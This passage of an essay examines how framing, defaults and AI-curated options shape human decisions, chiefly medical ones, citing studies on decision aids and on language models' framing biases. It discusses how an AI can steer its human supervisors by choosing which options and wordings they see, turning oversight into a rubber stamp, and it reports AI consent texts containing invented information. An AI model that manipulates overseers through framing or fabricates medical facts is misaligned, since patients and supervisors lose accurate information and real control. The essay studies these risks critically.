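Whoever presents the options also decides how to word the question. In *Framing the Default*, 74.9 per cent of people preferred the cheaper of two medicines when asked which to choose, but only 58.4 per cent did when asked which to reject. Preselecting one of the medicines had no clear effect. This is somewhat reassuring about defaults, but changing a preselected answer in a survey takes almost no effort. A default matters more when it takes effect because a busy supervisor hasn't replied.

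People are unlikely to choose an option that nobody mentions. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), participants facing a personal decision met AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the AI added a third option to the two that a participant had in mind, 20.0 per cent chose it, compared with 2.7 per cent in the control group. The added option may have helped those people a great deal, but an AI that generated it and left it out would have denied them that choice without their knowing. The avatars themselves may also have been persuasive, so the experiment doesn't separate the appeal of the option from that of its presentation.

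Removing options can help when everyone agrees on the goal. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. An AI rated the possible moves and let players choose only from those rated close to the best. They did about 30 per cent better than people playing alone, and over 2 per cent better than the AI alone. The rules of the game set the goal, so the AI could remove bad moves without settling what the players should value. But a medical AI that removes radiation as an option because fewer patients survive for five years puts five-year survival ahead of avoiding death on the operating table.

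In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn that human supervision can become a rubber stamp when a machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. The person still makes the final choice, but the machine has already set much of what determines it.

### Choosing among distributions

Rubi Hudson, who proposed the competing predictors for the intensive-care example, thinks it is much safer for people to choose an action after seeing its distribution of outcomes than to write down a utility function and have a program maximise it. Such a program pushes towards whatever its authors forgot to rule out, as in the story of King Midas, whereas a person comparing a few distributions isn't pushing in any particular direction. Hudson's argument assumes that the AI discloses what it knows about the outcomes. The argument is also weaker if an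 AI has picked those few options from a million others, because that selection can push towards the same overlooked outcomes.

One objection to direct choice is that it exposes people to framing every time they choose. A fixed loss function for deaths gives the same result whether the outcome is described as 200 of 600 people saved or 400 dead. In DeKay's experiment, people saw every outcome of both options with its probability, much as Hudson recommends, and the wording still changed their choices. Each option had at most two outcomes. An overseer would have to summarise distributions with far more outcomes, which leaves more room for slanted descriptions.

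Choosing case by case can also produce a result that nobody wants. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a certain gain of 240 dollars and a 25 per cent chance of 1,000. The second was between a certain loss of 750 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The certain gain and the risky loss were the most popular pair, chosen by 73 per cent, while 3 per cent chose the opposite pair. The totals are:

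| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The popular pair | Win 240 | Lose 760 |
| The opposite pair | Win 250 | Lose 750 |

The opposite pair is 10 dollars better whether the gamble wins or loses, and all 86 people in another group chose it when they saw the totals. A supervisor who approves an AI's actions one at a time could make the same mistake. A program that applied a loss function to the totals would avoid it, as long as the function assigned a lower loss to having more money.

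However, the numbers in a loss function also come from people's answers to questions, as the mammogram and arthritis examples show. Writing the function down means that framing affects the numbers only once, before the program runs, when there is time to repeat the questions in other words. Any mistake that remains will affect every decision, and a powerful optimiser may exploit it. The drawbacks of using either method everywhere would therefore outweigh the benefits.

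Direct choice suits rare, serious decisions, where people have time to see the options described in several ways. For frequent, minor decisions, it is more practical to use a loss function that has produced stable results under several wordings.

### Which remedies work

Tversky and Kahneman point out that framing effects would disappear if people converted every description into one standard form, such as survival rates. An AI could do the conversion for them. This would make choices consistent but not neutral, since a hospital that always used survival rates would always favour surgery.

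Describing the odds in both positive and negative terms is better than using only one. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions reduced the gap between the two wordings from about 24 percentage points to 10. But *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found that only 10 of 198 decision aids gave the same information both ways, while 66 used negative terms only.

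An AI could also ask the question twice, once in each wording, and treat a changed answer as a sign that the patient hasn't settled on a preference. Judging by the lung cancer figures, up to 74 per cent of people would give the same answer both times. Talking with a doctor would help the others more than a calculation would.

Natural frequencies, such as "8 in 100 people", are better than words like "common", and some readers understand them more accurately than percentages. But they can also change how likely a risk seems. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* found that, in three of four scenarios, people thought side effects more likely when they read frequencies than when they read percentages.

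The best-tested remedy is the patient decision aid, a leaflet, video or website that sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients work out what matters to them. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, covered 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants in its latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). According to *The Meaning of Screening*, decision aids raised knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made people nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. Aids with exercises for clarifying values also led to more choices that matched those values, and the review found no evidence of harm.

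Cochrane's *decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* explains that the trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing at all. The results show that a decision aid is better than usual care, but they don't show that two aids with the same figures and different wording would lead patients to the same treatment.

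AI systems could write such material for every patient. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* argues that AI could standardise the disclosure of risks, which now varies even among one surgeon's patients. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, specialists compared consent texts by DeepSeek-V4-pro with doctors' texts for the same 70 patients, without knowing which was which. The AI's texts had a median score of 60, against 50 for the doctors', and did better on risks, benefits and alternatives. But 27.1 per cent of the AI's texts contained invented information, and none of the doctors' did. Standardisation would also expose every patient to any slant in the standard text, whereas a slant in one doctor's explanations affects only that doctor's patients.

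Patients could partly guard against this by asking several independent systems to describe the same options, but a change in wording can shift all the systems in the same direction. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the records of 67 patients with brain aneurysms, weak spots in an artery that can burst. When the cases were written in the third person, ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended an operation called clipping for 17 patients, and Claude recommended it for 9. A patient who consulted all three might learn from the disagreement that the decision was close. But when the same cases were written in the patient's own voice, all three recommended clipping much less often, and comparing their answers wouldn't have revealed that shift.

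Describing outcomes as gains or losses can also affect language models' choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that models chose a safe option more often when outcomes were described as lives saved than as lives lost, and that extra information didn't remove the effect in most of the models. It also cites a study in which reasoning models were largely unaffected, so some systems would make better checkers than others. A hospital could test each candidate system by giving it the same case in both wordings, without having to agree on the right treatment.
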